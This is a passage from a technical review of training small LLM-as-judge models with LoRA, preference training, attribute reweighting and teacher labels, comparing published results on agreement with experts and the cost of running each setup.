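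|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.356 | 0.560 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, distilled from DeepSeek | 0.721 | – | – |
| o3-mini, with five examples | 0.818 | – | – |

Supervised fine-tuning barely helped Llama. Its agreement with the physicians fell from 0.151 to −0.047 by Krippendorff's alpha, which penalizes a constant shift in scores. After this training, Llama typically scored summaries two points lower than the physicians did, on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 5.

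The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make one more probable relative to the other. Croxford and colleagues made the pairs from the labels. The preferred output contained the physicians' median scores, and the rejected one had the same scores raised by one point, which was intended to make the judge less lenient. Llama's ICC rose to 0.560 and its alpha to 0.350, but its scores moved up, from typically two points too low to a median difference of zero. The intended mechanism can't explain this increase, and the study didn't include other kinds of pairs that might show the cause.

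Mixtral, a much larger model, gained 0.013 in total. One supervised run took 24 hours on two data-center GPUs, and one DPO run took 60. The gain may have been small because of the learning rate, rather than because a model starting at 0.733 had little left to learn from these labels. The rate for both stages was 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of the rate for Llama's supervised training. With the optimizers that teams normally use, each step changes an adapter parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, so even 5,000 steps would change it by only about 0.0005. At the 2 × 10⁻⁴ suggested in the previous section, 96 steps could change it by up to 0.02. Since a LoRA adapter starts by changing nothing, the trained Mixtral may have been nearly the same judge as the untrained one. The result is therefore weak evidence about what training can do for a good base model.

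OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better than either trained judge without any training, reaching 0.803 with instructions alone and 0.818 with five examples. When Croxford and colleagues substituted it for one of the physicians, the panel's reliability did not change significantly. The untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen also beat the trained Llama by a wide margin, so choosing a stronger base model would have helped more than training the weaker one. The 95% intervals are 0.451 to 0.648 for the trained Llama and 0.772 to 0.854 for o3-mini. They are probably too narrow, because many of the scores come from the same 40 summaries, but the gap between them is large.

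This study differed from the psychological study in more than the number of labels. Each prompt contained several clinical notes and the summary, with a median length of about 9,000 tokens, and the judge had to return all nine scores at once. Grading thoroughness means finding facts in the notes that the summary leaves out. An 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to do this reliably, even if it has learned the physicians' standard. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced Llama's ICC to 0.004, which suggests that it already handled long prompts poorly. The reasoning model's advantage over GPT-4o was largest on attributes that require a broad view of the notes, such as whether the summary synthesizes them, and scores alone are a poor way to teach that skill.

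### One adapter for each search topic

Much smaller training sets can be enough when the base model already has the necessary skill. Researchers compare search engines on fixed document collections. For each query, or topic, a human assessor marks a pool of documents as relevant or not. A newer search engine will return some documents the assessor never marked, and researchers commonly count these as irrelevant, which puts the new engine at a disadvantage. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, trained a separate LoRA adapter for each topic to judge the unmarked documents as the original assessor would have.

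Their base model was monoT5, a ranking model with 222 million parameters, and each rank-64 adapter added 26 million. They trained adapters on 64, 128, 192 or 256 documents per topic. About one document in eight was relevant, so the smallest set contained around eight relevant documents. To keep the adapter from labeling every document irrelevant, they weighted errors on relevant documents 19 times as heavily in the loss as errors on irrelevant ones. Oversampling the relevant documents worked no better.

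The table shows results on a collection of 54 topics. Alpha measures agreement with the assessors on individual documents. The other columns give Spearman correlations between two rankings of search engines, one based on human labels alone and one in which the judge supplies the missing labels. The engines are ranked by NDCG, a score that gives the most weight to the top results, computed over the first 10 or the first 50 results. The bottom row gives the best result in each column from 20 prompted judges. These are five models, including GPT-4o, each run with two prompts, with and without eight examples.

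| Labels per topic | Alpha | Engine ranking, top 10 results | Engine ranking, top 50 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.810 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 128 | 0.808 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 192 | 0.831 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 0.877 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Best prompted judge | 0.575 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Gienapp and colleagues separately tested accuracy, precision and recall on held-out documents and found that more labels helped, with diminishing returns beyond 128. The alphas, however, are flat from 64 to 128 labels and rise most from 192 to 256. On the top 10 results, 128 labels did slightly worse than 64, but the difference is smaller than the intervals of about ±0.05. The study's recommendation of 100 to 200 labels per topic is reasonable, but 128 is not a sharp threshold.

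The prompted judges' alphas ranged from 0.320 to 0.575. These judges called too many documents relevant for every search engine, so they still ranked the engines in roughly the right order. On the top 10 results, the best prompted judge was statistically indistinguishable from even the 256-label adapter. On the top 50, where the judges had to supply more of the labels, the adapters were clearly better.

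The alphas may not carry over to an ordinary pool of documents, because chance-corrected measures can change considerably with the share of relevant documents. Calling every unmarked document irrelevant gave an alpha of −0.335, which by the usual formula is possible only if about half or more of the compared documents were relevant. Gienapp and colleagues put the normal share at 3 to 12%.

An important reason so few labels were enough is that the base model, monoT5, had already learned to judge relevance from MS MARCO, a large collection that is also the source of the passages in the 54-topic test. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines ranking models of this kind as judges. Gienapp and colleagues give no alpha for monoT5 without an adapter, so it is unclear how much of the 0.81 came from the 64 labels. The adapters' average precision was nearly perfect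 on the two MS MARCO collections but only 0.70 to 0.75 on Robust04, which is outside monoT5's training data.

Gienapp and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using about 1,200 labels per topic. Accuracy and recall were the same, but LoRA's precision was 0.05 to 0.1 lower. Precision can drop this much with little change in accuracy because relevant documents are rare. For example, if a judge finds all 60 relevant documents in a set of 1,000, a drop in precision from 0.90 to 0.80 raises false alarms from about 7 to 15 but lowers accuracy only from 99.3% to 98.5%. Some of the loss may be avoidable, because both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

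Gienapp and colleagues deliberately overfit each adapter to one topic and one assessor, and they warn that using it on another topic is invalid. For the pharmacist, this would mean training a separate adapter for each patient question. An adapter trained on 128 answers to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen would be no use for a question about antibiotics. Covering all 54 topics in the study at 128 labels each would take 6,912 labels. The study is good evidence that a small adapter can learn one person's view of one question, but a judge that has to handle new questions needs labels spread over many questions.

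### Scoring answers about the Singapore Prison Service

*More Human, More Efficient* (Wang and Lee, 2026) comes closest to the pharmacist's situation, with several hundred answers, expert scores and a very small general model, but its main result is the hardest to trust. Wang and Lee wrote 97 questions about text from the Singapore Prison Service's website and had seven small models answer each one, giving 679 answers. Expert annotators gave each answer two sets of scores from −2 to 2 on six criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness. The researchers kept both sets to preserve disagreement, and trained a rank-16 adapter on a 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B to output the six scores.

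They enlarged the training data by rewording the instructions and changing the order of the question, context and answer. They also masked random, non-essential tokens during training. Alpha was 0.577 with these measures and 0.430 without them, or 0.438 without them but with early stopping. The best of the prompted GPT models, GPT-5-mini, reached 0.246, while GPT-5.2 had 0.205 and GPT-4o had 0.196.

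Wang and Lee augmented the data before splitting it into 90% for training and 10% for testing, but they should have split it first. If each item had four versions and the split assigned them at random, about 999 in 1,000 test items would have a near-copy in the training set, because the chance that the other three versions all landed in the test set is 0.1³. Some of the rise from 0.430 to 0.577 may therefore be memorization, and it is impossible to tell how much.

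The result without augmentation avoids this problem and is safer to use, but it may still be too high. The paper doesn't mention keeping all seven answers to a question, or both sets of scores for an answer, on the same side of the split. The test set was also small, at about 68 answers before augmentation, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

The reported lead over GPT is also inconsistent. It is 0.23 in the abstract and 0.33 in the results section, and the results table supports 0.33. One wrong digit could explain the abstract's figure, since an alpha of 0.477 instead of 0.577 would produce it. The unaugmented judge leads GPT by 0.18.

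Even that lead may be partly due to weak prompts. The paper's sample prompt names the six criteria and the score range but omits the descriptions of each level. On conciseness, for example, the rubric defines 0 as "some unnecessary wording but overall acceptable length", while a model without the rubric might give such an answer a 1. If the GPT models received the same prompt, they lacked information that the trained judge could infer from its labels. Automatic prompt optimization also reduced GPT-4o's alpha from 0.196 to 0.010 and GPT-5.2's from 0.205 to 0.047. Optimization shouldn't make a prompt much worse, so the setup may have been faulty.

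The study also doesn't show how much Qwen3-1.7B gained. Wang and Lee left its base model out of the comparison because, they write, it could not produce the target labels even after extensive fine-tuning. They probably mean the version without instruction training, since their fine-tuned judge did produce labels. The paper doesn't include the useful comparison, which would be with the instruction-trained version given a good prompt. It also omits the agreement between the two sets of human scores, so there is no ceiling against which to judge an alpha of 0.43 or 0.577.

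A second experiment, on GoEmotions, a public dataset for classifying emotions in text, also supports the general idea. The same method without augmentation reached 78.2% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.497, while no prompted GPT model exceeded 51.8% and 0.410. Augmentation raised the trained model's figures to 81.6% and 0.638. Emotion labels depend heavily on annotators' conventions, such as where to draw the line between annoyance and anger, and even a 1.7-billion-parameter model can learn such conventions from examples.

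### When the gains are large

Low starting agreement is the most obvious condition for a large gain. In the psychological study, the untrained judges' ICCs on tone varied by 0.52 and the trained judges' by only 0.05, so the gains differed mostly because the judges started at different levels. The soft prompts on FairBotBench showed the same pattern. A large gain may therefore be less impressive than it sounds, and the final agreement and its distance from the human ceiling matter more to a team deciding whether to use a judge.

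Low starting agreement doesn't guarantee a large gain from training. On the patient-record summaries, Llama 3.1 8B started with an agreement of 0.332, and supervised fine-tuning raised it by only 0.024. Training works best when the model can already find the relevant evidence in the text but doesn't yet weigh it as the experts do. A 7-billion-parameter model can follow a short story about two people, and monoT5 could already match a passage to a query. Checking a summary against several clinical notes is harder, and stronger models produced the better results on that task.

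The experts' standard also has to contain something that the prompt doesn't convey. The rules for rating emotional investment take months to learn, and a search assessor's idea of relevance may not be written down anywhere. In both cases, labels provided information that short instructions had not. In contrast, the developers of the physicians' instrument had refined its definitions and tested them with several raters. A strong model given the full text could apply it well, which left less for labels to add. The pharmacist can test this by writing down the reasons for 30 or so disputed verdicts and adding them to the prompt. If agreement rises to near the human ceiling, the standard was easy to put into words and training is unnecessary.

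All the large gains came from tests that closely resembled the training data. The psychologists' judges rated stories about the same pictures as in training, each search adapter handled the same query, and the prison-service judge scored answers about the same website. This suits a team whose judge will do one stable job. The label counts in these studies, from 64 to about 1,600, show how many labels it took to learn a single standard on familiar material.

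## Gains in general preference judging, and what more labels add

The studies with large gains each gave the judge one standard to learn. Many teams want a judge that picks the response people would prefer on any subject, which involves many standards and often noisier labels. *JudgeProfile* tests LoRA on this kind of judging. Training on 256 labels from each of 17 datasets made almost no difference on average, while training on all the available labels added between 1.6 and 9.2 percentage points.

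### LoRA on 17 preference datasets

The researchers assembled 50,013 pairs of responses from public datasets of chatbot conversations, summaries, answers based on web searches and tests of instruction following. The judge reads a query and two responses and chooses the better one. The researchers dropped 3,092 pairs whose reference label was a tie, which left 35,156 for training and 11,765 for testing. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5, along with Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for fine-tuning and for reweighting, an alternative explained in the next subsection.

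| Method and labels per dataset | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained accuracy | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| LoRA, 256 | +1.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −2.1 |
| Reweighting, 32 | +2.2 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Reweighting, 64 | +2.2 | +1.1 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| Reweighting, 128 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Reweighting, 256 | +4.0 | +4.1 | +1.7 | +3.3 |
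| LoRA, all labels | +9.2 | +6.8 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Reweighting, all labels | +5.7 | +4.8 | +3.5 | +5.1 |

With 256 labels per dataset, or 4,352 in all, LoRA lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 points. The test set is large enough that random selection of test pairs can explain a change of only about 1 point in either direction. The changes of +1.9 and −2.1 points are larger, but the researchers trained each judge only once with each number of labels, so another run might have given a different result.

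The number of labels used to train each adapter depends on whether the researchers pooled the datasets. The appendix describes the fine-tuning as "per-source", which most naturally means that each dataset had its own adapter, trained on 256 pairs. In that case, "all labels" means about 2,070 pairs per adapter on average, ranging from 463 to 3,361. LoRA would then have started to help somewhere between 256 and roughly 2,000 labels, which many teams could collect. If one adapter was trained on all the datasets together, the two counts are 4,352 and 35,156, which is much less encouraging for a small team.

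The paper doesn't give the LoRA rank, learning rate or number of epochs. With batches of 16, 256 examples make only 16 steps per epoch, so a learning rate that works for 2,000 examples may leave an adapter barely trained after 256. The near-zero result applies to one set of training settings, and a better set might gain more from the same labels.

Among the Qwen models, the weakest gained the most. Their accuracies ranged from 63.8% to 70.8% before training and from 72.9% to 75.7% after training on all the labels. The judges of psychological narratives converged in a similar way. After training on all the labels, the 4-billion-parameter judge was about as accurate as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3, which scored 72.7%, the highest of the study's 21 untrained judges. With 256 labels per dataset, however, the 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 65.7%, while the untrained 9-billion-parameter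 model scored 66.7%, so switching to the next larger model would have helped more than training at that budget.

Some of the improvement probably comes from naming a winner more often rather than from judging preferences better. The untrained 4-billion-parameter judge was right on 33.7% of the summary pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Untrained judges could declare a tie, which can't match a reference label that names a winner, and unreadable verdicts also counted as errors. A judge could therefore gain many points on the summaries just by always naming a winner. The summary dataset accounts for 2.3 of the 5.7 points that the 4-billion-parameter judge gained from reweighting with all labels. The paper doesn't break down the LoRA gains by dataset, but they may have the same source.

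About 66% of the test pairs have reference labels based on human preferences, 11% have labels from AI models, and 24% have labels from benchmarks, some of which define the winner as the response with the correct answer. Most of the human labels record the preferences of ordinary users or hired annotators, so the results are only indirect evidence about learning an expert's standard. Noise in these labels would also hide part of any gain.

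The gains with all labels may also be too high because training and test pairs can share a question. The paper doesn't mention keeping all pairs for a question in the same set. One of its datasets, MT-Bench, has only 80 questions but contributes 2,317 training pairs and 783 test pairs, which means many questions must appear in both sets.

### Reweighting separate attribute judgments

*JudgeProfile* separates a verdict into how a judge compares two responses on individual attributes and how much weight each attribute has in the final choice. Reweighting changes only these weights and targets one of the four causes of disagreement described earlier, a difference in priorities.

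The researchers start with a list of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, completeness, conciseness and warmth. For each one, they ask the frozen judge which response has more of it, then swap the order of the responses and ask again. The attribute gets a value of +1 if the judge chooses response A both times, −1 if it chooses B both times, and 0 if the answers conflict or the judge reports no difference. Each pair of responses becomes a row of 87 numbers, d₁ to d₈₇.

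They then fit a logistic regression to the reference labels, separately for each dataset:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)))

Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. With 32 labels and 87 weights, many sets of weights would fit perfectly, so the regression needs a penalty on large weights to produce a sensible set.

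Suppose answer A to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen is short and gives only the dose, while answer B is longer and warns about bleeding. The judge rates A more concise (+1) and B more complete (−1), and the other attributes are 0. If the judge's own verdicts imply weights of 0.8 on conciseness and 0.5 on completeness, the weighted sum is 0.3 and the probability that A is better is 57%. The pharmacist's labels might instead imply weights of 0.3 and 1.2, which give a sum of −0.9 and a probability of 29%, so the reweighted judge correctly chooses B.

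With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat LoRA on all four judges. On three of them, reweighting with only 32 labels beat LoRA with 256. The fourth, Qwen3.5-27B, started out the strongest and got slightly worse with 32 or 64 labels. In a separate experiment with nine judges, three datasets and ten random draws of labels, the gains mostly levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. With all the labels, LoRA beat reweighting on the three Qwen models by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

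The researchers suggest that an overall label shows which response should win but not which of the judge's attribute judgments or priorities should change. A few labels therefore give fine-tuning little evidence about what to change, whereas reweighting fits only 88 numbers. With more labels, fine-tuning can learn things that a weighted sum can't express, such as an attribute that matters only for certain questions. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a poor LoRA recipe as the cause. The explanation also can't hold for all small label sets, since LoRA judges have learned from a few hundred labels or fewer when the standard was narrow.

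Reweighting relies on the judge comparing attributes well. The main evidence that judges do this is that when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. That figure includes only comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When the researchers used a single order, agreement on attributes (76.5%) was no higher than agreement on the overall winner (76.7%). Judges that chose different winners also agreed much less on some of the most important attributes, including the correctness of the final answer (66%) and factual accuracy (64%). If a pharmacist cares mainly about whether the dose is right, changing a weight can't fix a judge's errors about doses.

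Results on individual datasets show this limit. On JudgeBench, where correctness largely decides the winner, reweighting with all labels lowered Qwen3.5-4B from 81.2% to 66.2% and Qwen3.5-9B from 80.5% to 64.3%. The regression left out the judge's overall verdict, which was better than the weighted sum of the attributes. Adding that verdict as an 88th input would be an easy remedy, though the researchers didn't test it.

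A very large gain can be just as misleading. On the RM-Bench pairs, reweighting raised average accuracy across 21 judges from 65% to 94%. In the version of the dataset that the researchers used, the better response was nearly always plain and short, and the longer one won only 3.8% of the time. A regression could score well there by penalizing length and formatting. The average gain was 5.5 points over all 17 datasets, but 4.0 points without RM-Bench. The fitted weights are easy to read, so a team can check whether its judge has learned a similar shortcut.

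The main drawback of reweighting is the number of calls it needs. Asking about 87 attributes in two orders takes 174 calls for each pair of responses, while a fine-tuned judge needs one, or two if it also checks both orders. The researchers tested a smaller version that keeps the six attributes with the largest weights and needs 12 calls. With all labels, it gained 4.8 points on Qwen3.5-4B, 4.2 on the 9-billion-parameter model, 2.5 on the 27-billion-parameter model and 3.8 on Llama 4 Scout. These were 71% to 87% of the full version's gains. Writing the same six attributes into the judge's prompt as a rubric gained 3.0, 1.4, 2.5 and 1.2 points on the same four judges, respectively, so fitted weights were better on three of them and about equal on the other.

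The researchers chose those six attributes using the full training sets, so the results don't show that 256 labels are enough to find them. A team with few labels could ask its expert to name the attributes instead. The pharmacist's list could include whether an answer mentions interactions with the patient's other medicines, which is more specific than any of the 87.

### Thousands of human ratings of health answers

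A larger set of human labels doesn't guarantee a good judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* reports experiments with 5,683 human ratings of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Each rating is a score from 0 to 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy or completeness. The researchers trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 to 64 on three open models, then compared the models' scores with human ratings of 405 answers to different questions. The table gives the linear correlation with the human ratings over all four criteria.

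| Judge | Untrained | Rated examples in the prompt | Best LoRA version | LoRA, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | 0.106 | 0.184 | 0.127 | 0.136 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.124 | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.098 | 0.107 |

Sarvam-M's correlation was higher with up to three rated examples for each language and criterion than with training on thousands of labels, and Gemma's was about the same with either. Only Aya, which started near zero, clearly did better with training. All these correlations are low. They rest on 1,620 scores, which gives each an uncertainty of at least ±0.05, so the small differences between methods mean little. The results in the LoRA column are also biased upward, because each is the best of two or three versions on the same test answers. Gemma's other two LoRA versions scored 0.090 and 0.102, below the untrained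 model.

Before training, the judges' scores varied about a third as much as the human scores. After training, they varied slightly more than the human scores, and more than twice as much when judging accuracy. But they were hardly better aligned with the human scores, so judging the training a success from the distribution of scores alone would have been a mistake. For completeness, the average correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.079.

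The quality of the labels is a more likely explanation for the poor result than their number. Each criterion had about 1,420 ratings, close to the 1,572 narratives that produced a large gain in the psychological study. Experts had rated those narratives, while the health ratings came from 15 annotators. The dataset merges the annotators' judgments without identifying who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed. On the study's other benchmark, which has three raters per answer, correlations between pairs of raters were only 0.36 to 0.47. If the health ratings are similarly noisy, much of what the adapters had to learn was disagreement among annotators.

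The researchers also combined the two approaches by giving three human-rated examples to a preference-trained version of Sarvam-M. It reached 0.184, the same as the untrained model with examples. However, it improved on the untrained judge on all four criteria, while examples alone left completeness about the same. Human-rated examples in the prompt can therefore still help a trained judge, although the test covered only one model.

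### Training on a larger model's labels

Teams that can't afford thousands of expert labels can have a larger model, the teacher, label the training data. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) ‌trained How2Judge this way in *How2Everything*. How2Judge is an 8-billion-parameter judge that checks step-by-step instructions against a reference version for critical failures, which are faults that would prevent the user from achieving the goal. For example, instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment fail if they omit the required 30-day wait for the other owners to respond.

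Chang and colleagues first used human labels to check the teacher. In early trials, some annotators treated every difference from the reference as critical and others missed obvious failures, so agreement among them was low, with an alpha of only 0.273. The researchers then improved the training material, selected annotators with a short test, and had three people label the same 200 items. Alpha was 0.593. Five large models given the same detailed guidelines agreed with the human majority on 76.5% to 83.0% of items, with GPT-5 the highest. Individual annotators agreed with their colleagues on 84.7% to 88.5%, so the teacher was slightly below human level.

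GPT-5 then labelled 73,000 sets of instructions written by 14 different models, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on those labels for three epochs. At the price they give for GPT-5's judgments, 73,000 labels would cost about $156, less than four of the medical labels priced earlier at $42 each. On the 200 human-labelled items, How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% and with the human majority on 80.5%. Because each verdict has only two possible values, these percentages determine how the errors overlap:

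| | How2Judge right | How2Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 right | 154 | 12 | 166 |
| GPT-5 wrong | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 161 | 39 | 200 |

The small judge repeated 27 of GPT-5's 34 errors. If the two models' errors were unrelated, it would have repeated only about seven. Some of the overlap probably comes from ambiguous items on which the annotators disagreed, but training on GPT-5's labels should produce much of it, because nothing in the training data marks which labels are wrong.

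The student disagreed with GPT-5 on 21% of the items that GPT-5 got wrong, but on only 7% of those GPT-5 got right. We would expect this if some of GPT-5's errors are random. Training on many examples averages out random errors, because nothing in the text predicts them, but the student can still learn errors that follow a pattern.

Teacher labels can therefore transfer the output format, the scale and a standard that the teacher already applies well. They suited How2Judge because its designers had written the standard down in detail and GPT-5 could follow it. They can't transfer expert preferences that the teacher's labels don't reflect. If GPT-5 rejects every answer that only advises the patient to ask before combining two drugs, and the pharmacist would accept some of them, training on more GPT-5 labels will make the student reject them more consistently. In the How2Judge test, a perfect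 copy of GPT-5 would have agreed with people on 83% of items, 2.5 points more than the student did. With 200 items, that gap is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Combining teacher labels with expert labels

A few hundred expert labels are most useful where the teacher and the experts differ. A team can first use them to choose the teacher, as was done for How2Judge, where the five candidates differed by 6.5 points. The team can then read the disagreements on a development set and revise the teacher's prompt before the teacher labels data in bulk. Improving the teacher at this stage improves the labels used to train the student.

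If a better prompt isn't enough, the team could reweight the teacher. It would fit the weights to the expert labels, use the reweighted teacher to label perhaps 10,000 pairs, and train a small judge to reproduce those verdicts. With six attributes, the labeling would take 120,000 teacher calls, but only once. The finished judge would then need one call per pair instead of twelve, which avoids the main drawback of reweighting. The studies of reweighting and How2Judge didn't test this combination, so the team should first try it on a small batch.

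A team can also train on the teacher's labels first and the experts' labels afterwards. The search-relevance adapters were trained in a similar order, with a base model that had learned relevance from a large general collection and was then adapted on 64 to 256 labels from one assessor. Mixing the two kinds of label is likely to work less well. Among 73,000 teacher labels, 300 expert labels make up 0.4% of the training set, so the judge will mostly learn the teacher's labels where the two conflict, unless the team gives the expert labels extra weight. In the second stage, the development items used to choose the checkpoint should have expert labels rather than the teacher's.

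With 500 expert labels, the team could use 200 to correct the teacher or the student and keep 300 for the final test. The most informative test items would be those on which the teacher and the pharmacist disagree, since they show whether the expert labels changed the student's verdicts.

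## Inference cost and the break-even point

A team pays for expert labels before the judge grades any answers. It can recover that money if the fine-tuned judge is cheaper to run than the alternative or makes fewer mistakes. The savings in running cost are easier to calculate, but published figures often combine the effects of several changes, some of which need no training.

### The cost of one judgment

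Providers of hosted models usually charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input:

cost per judgment = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose the pharmacist's prompt contains an 800-token rubric and 400 tokens of question and answer, and a large judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning with its verdict. The table uses assumed prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and shows the effect of one change at a time.

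| Setup | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, with reasoning, three calls | 3,600 | 900 | $14.40 |
| One call instead of three | 1,200 | 300 | $4.80 |
| Verdict only, in one token | 1,200 | 1 | $2.41 |
| Rubric removed from the prompt | 400 | 1 | $0.81 |
| Small model at a twentieth of the price | 400 | 1 | $0.04 |

The total saving is about 350-fold, but the smaller model accounts for only a factor of 20. Dropping the repeated calls and the reasoning saves a factor of six, and a team could do both with the large prompted judge, at some risk to accuracy. The table does not list LoRA as a saving, because training saves money only if it makes one of these changes possible without losing too much agreement.

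On a team's own hardware, the formula is different:

cost per judgment = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ judgments per hour

The hourly cost includes hours when the hardware is idle. Suppose a GPU costs $1 an hour and the judge can grade 45,000 answers an hour, close to the speed *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured for an 8-billion-parameter judge. If the GPU is always busy, 1,000 judgments cost about $0.02. If the team leaves it on all month, for about $730, to grade only 100,000 answers, 1,000 judgments cost $7.30. Grading all the answers in one three-hour batch would reduce this to $0.03. Teams that need immediate verdicts can't batch, so they need to estimate their costs from their actual traffic.

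### Smaller models and shorter outputs

Yang and colleagues measured how model size and output length each affect judging time. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL on about 16,000 examples and timed each one judging 1,000 items on one consumer GPU. The judge wrote its reasoning before the decision in full mode and gave only the decision in fast mode. The last column shows agreement with human labels on one of their test sets, presumably in full mode.

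| Parameters | Full mode | Fast mode | Speedup | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 min 52 s | 1 min 19 s | 12.8× | 76.8% |
| 4 billion | 8 min 24 s | 39 s | 12.9× | 69.3% |
| 2 billion | 4 min 5 s | 18 s | 13.6× | 71.5% |

Moving from 8 to 2 billion parameters makes the judge about 4 times as fast, and dropping the reasoning makes it another 13 to 14 times as fast, which multiplies to a combined speedup of 56 times. Dropping the reasoning has such a large effect because a model can process all its input tokens in parallel but has to write output tokens one after another.

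Agreement is about 5 points lower with the smaller model. The loss from dropping the reasoning is unknown, because Yang and colleagues describe the loss in fast mode as marginal but give no accuracy figure for it.

Other studies did measure this loss, in judges without task-specific training. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on RewardBench. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.5 points on average, but the gain varied widely between categories:

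| Category | Verdict only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% |

On safety, a detailed rubric without reasoning reached 95.3%, higher than either. That is encouraging for a judge that has to apply a written policy, such as the pharmacist's judge.

Reasoning costs more in practice than Jayarao and colleagues suggest when they describe it as cheap because it took only 1.8 times as much computation. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, using 82% more tokens makes a judgment roughly four times as expensive, and the time it takes can increase by an even larger factor.

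Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, make the opposite mistake. They asked small judges whether an answer was correct, given a reference answer, and allowed either 10 or 8,192 output tokens. They put the saving from short verdicts at nearly 800-fold, but this figure counts only output tokens and assumes that the judge uses its entire allowance. With a 1,000-token prompt and the same price ratio, the saving would be about 32-fold if the longer verdict took 8,192 tokens, and only about threefold if it took 500.

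Their accuracy results are more useful. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges did better with short verdicts, perhaps because they mainly had to compare a final answer with the reference. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. Qwen3-4B averaged about 88% with or without reasoning, but this average hid a large loss on one task. Its accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to fell from 94.6% with reasoning to 71.4% without it.

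A judge fine-tuned on one rubric may lose less from skipping the reasoning than these untrained models do. In Chiang and colleagues' experiments, reasoning did not help on familiar material once the judge had learned to predict the expected score. The pharmacist's team can check this by comparing a verdict-only judge with a reasoning one on the development labels.

### Shorter prompts, fewer calls and shared base models

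Training a judge on examples can remove the need to include them in every prompt. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiments, adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by only 4.5 points and took more than eight times as much computation. The financial saving from removing examples may be smaller with a hosted model, because providers often discount text that repeats at the start of every call. Shortening the rubric also saves little when the material being judged is long, as with the 9,000-token patient records.

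A verdict-only judge also needs fewer repeated calls. Teams sample a reasoning judge several times partly to estimate how often it would output "pass". With a verdict-only judge, they can read that probability from the verdict tokens in one call. Reweighting and checking both orders still take extra calls.

Sharing a base model saves money mainly by reducing GPU idle time. Goel and colleagues keep hundreds of adapters, each about 3% of the base model's size, on one GPU. For a 3-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit form, the base takes 6 gigabytes and each adapter about 0.18, so a hundred judges need about 24 gigabytes instead of the 600 that separate full models would need. Six judges that are each busy for 10% of the day can share one GPU instead of using six that are mostly idle.

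But sharing doesn't reduce the work for each verdict. Every adapter changes the base model's calculations, so the server has to process the same answer again for each criterion. A prompted judge can grade all the criteria in one call. This cut the cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash by 44% in an experiment in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), though Huynh and colleagues found that verdicts from separate calls often agree better with human raters.

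### Luna-2's reported savings

Luna-2 runs a small judge on a shared base model and gets a one-token verdict from a single call. Goel and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1, which wrote out its reasoning and judged each item three times. With inputs averaging 1,250 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter Luna-2 judge took about 150 milliseconds and GPT-4.1 took about 3 seconds. They report that Luna-2 cut costs more than 80-fold, but their cost figures conflict, and they work for Galileo, which sells the system.

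Goel and colleagues list prices of $0.02 per million tokens for Luna-2 and $2.00 for GPT-4.1, a 100-fold difference, but their table of costs per 1,000 evaluations gives $0.01 and $3.60, a 360-fold difference. At $0.02 per million tokens, 1,000 evaluations of this length would cost $0.025. The $3.60 looks too low for three separate runs of GPT-4.1, since the input alone would cost $7.50. They also report that Luna-2 saves customers over $30 million a year while processing more than 100 billion tokens a month, but at $3.60 per 1,000 evaluations, judging 100 billion tokens a month with GPT-4.1 would cost only about $3.5 million a year.

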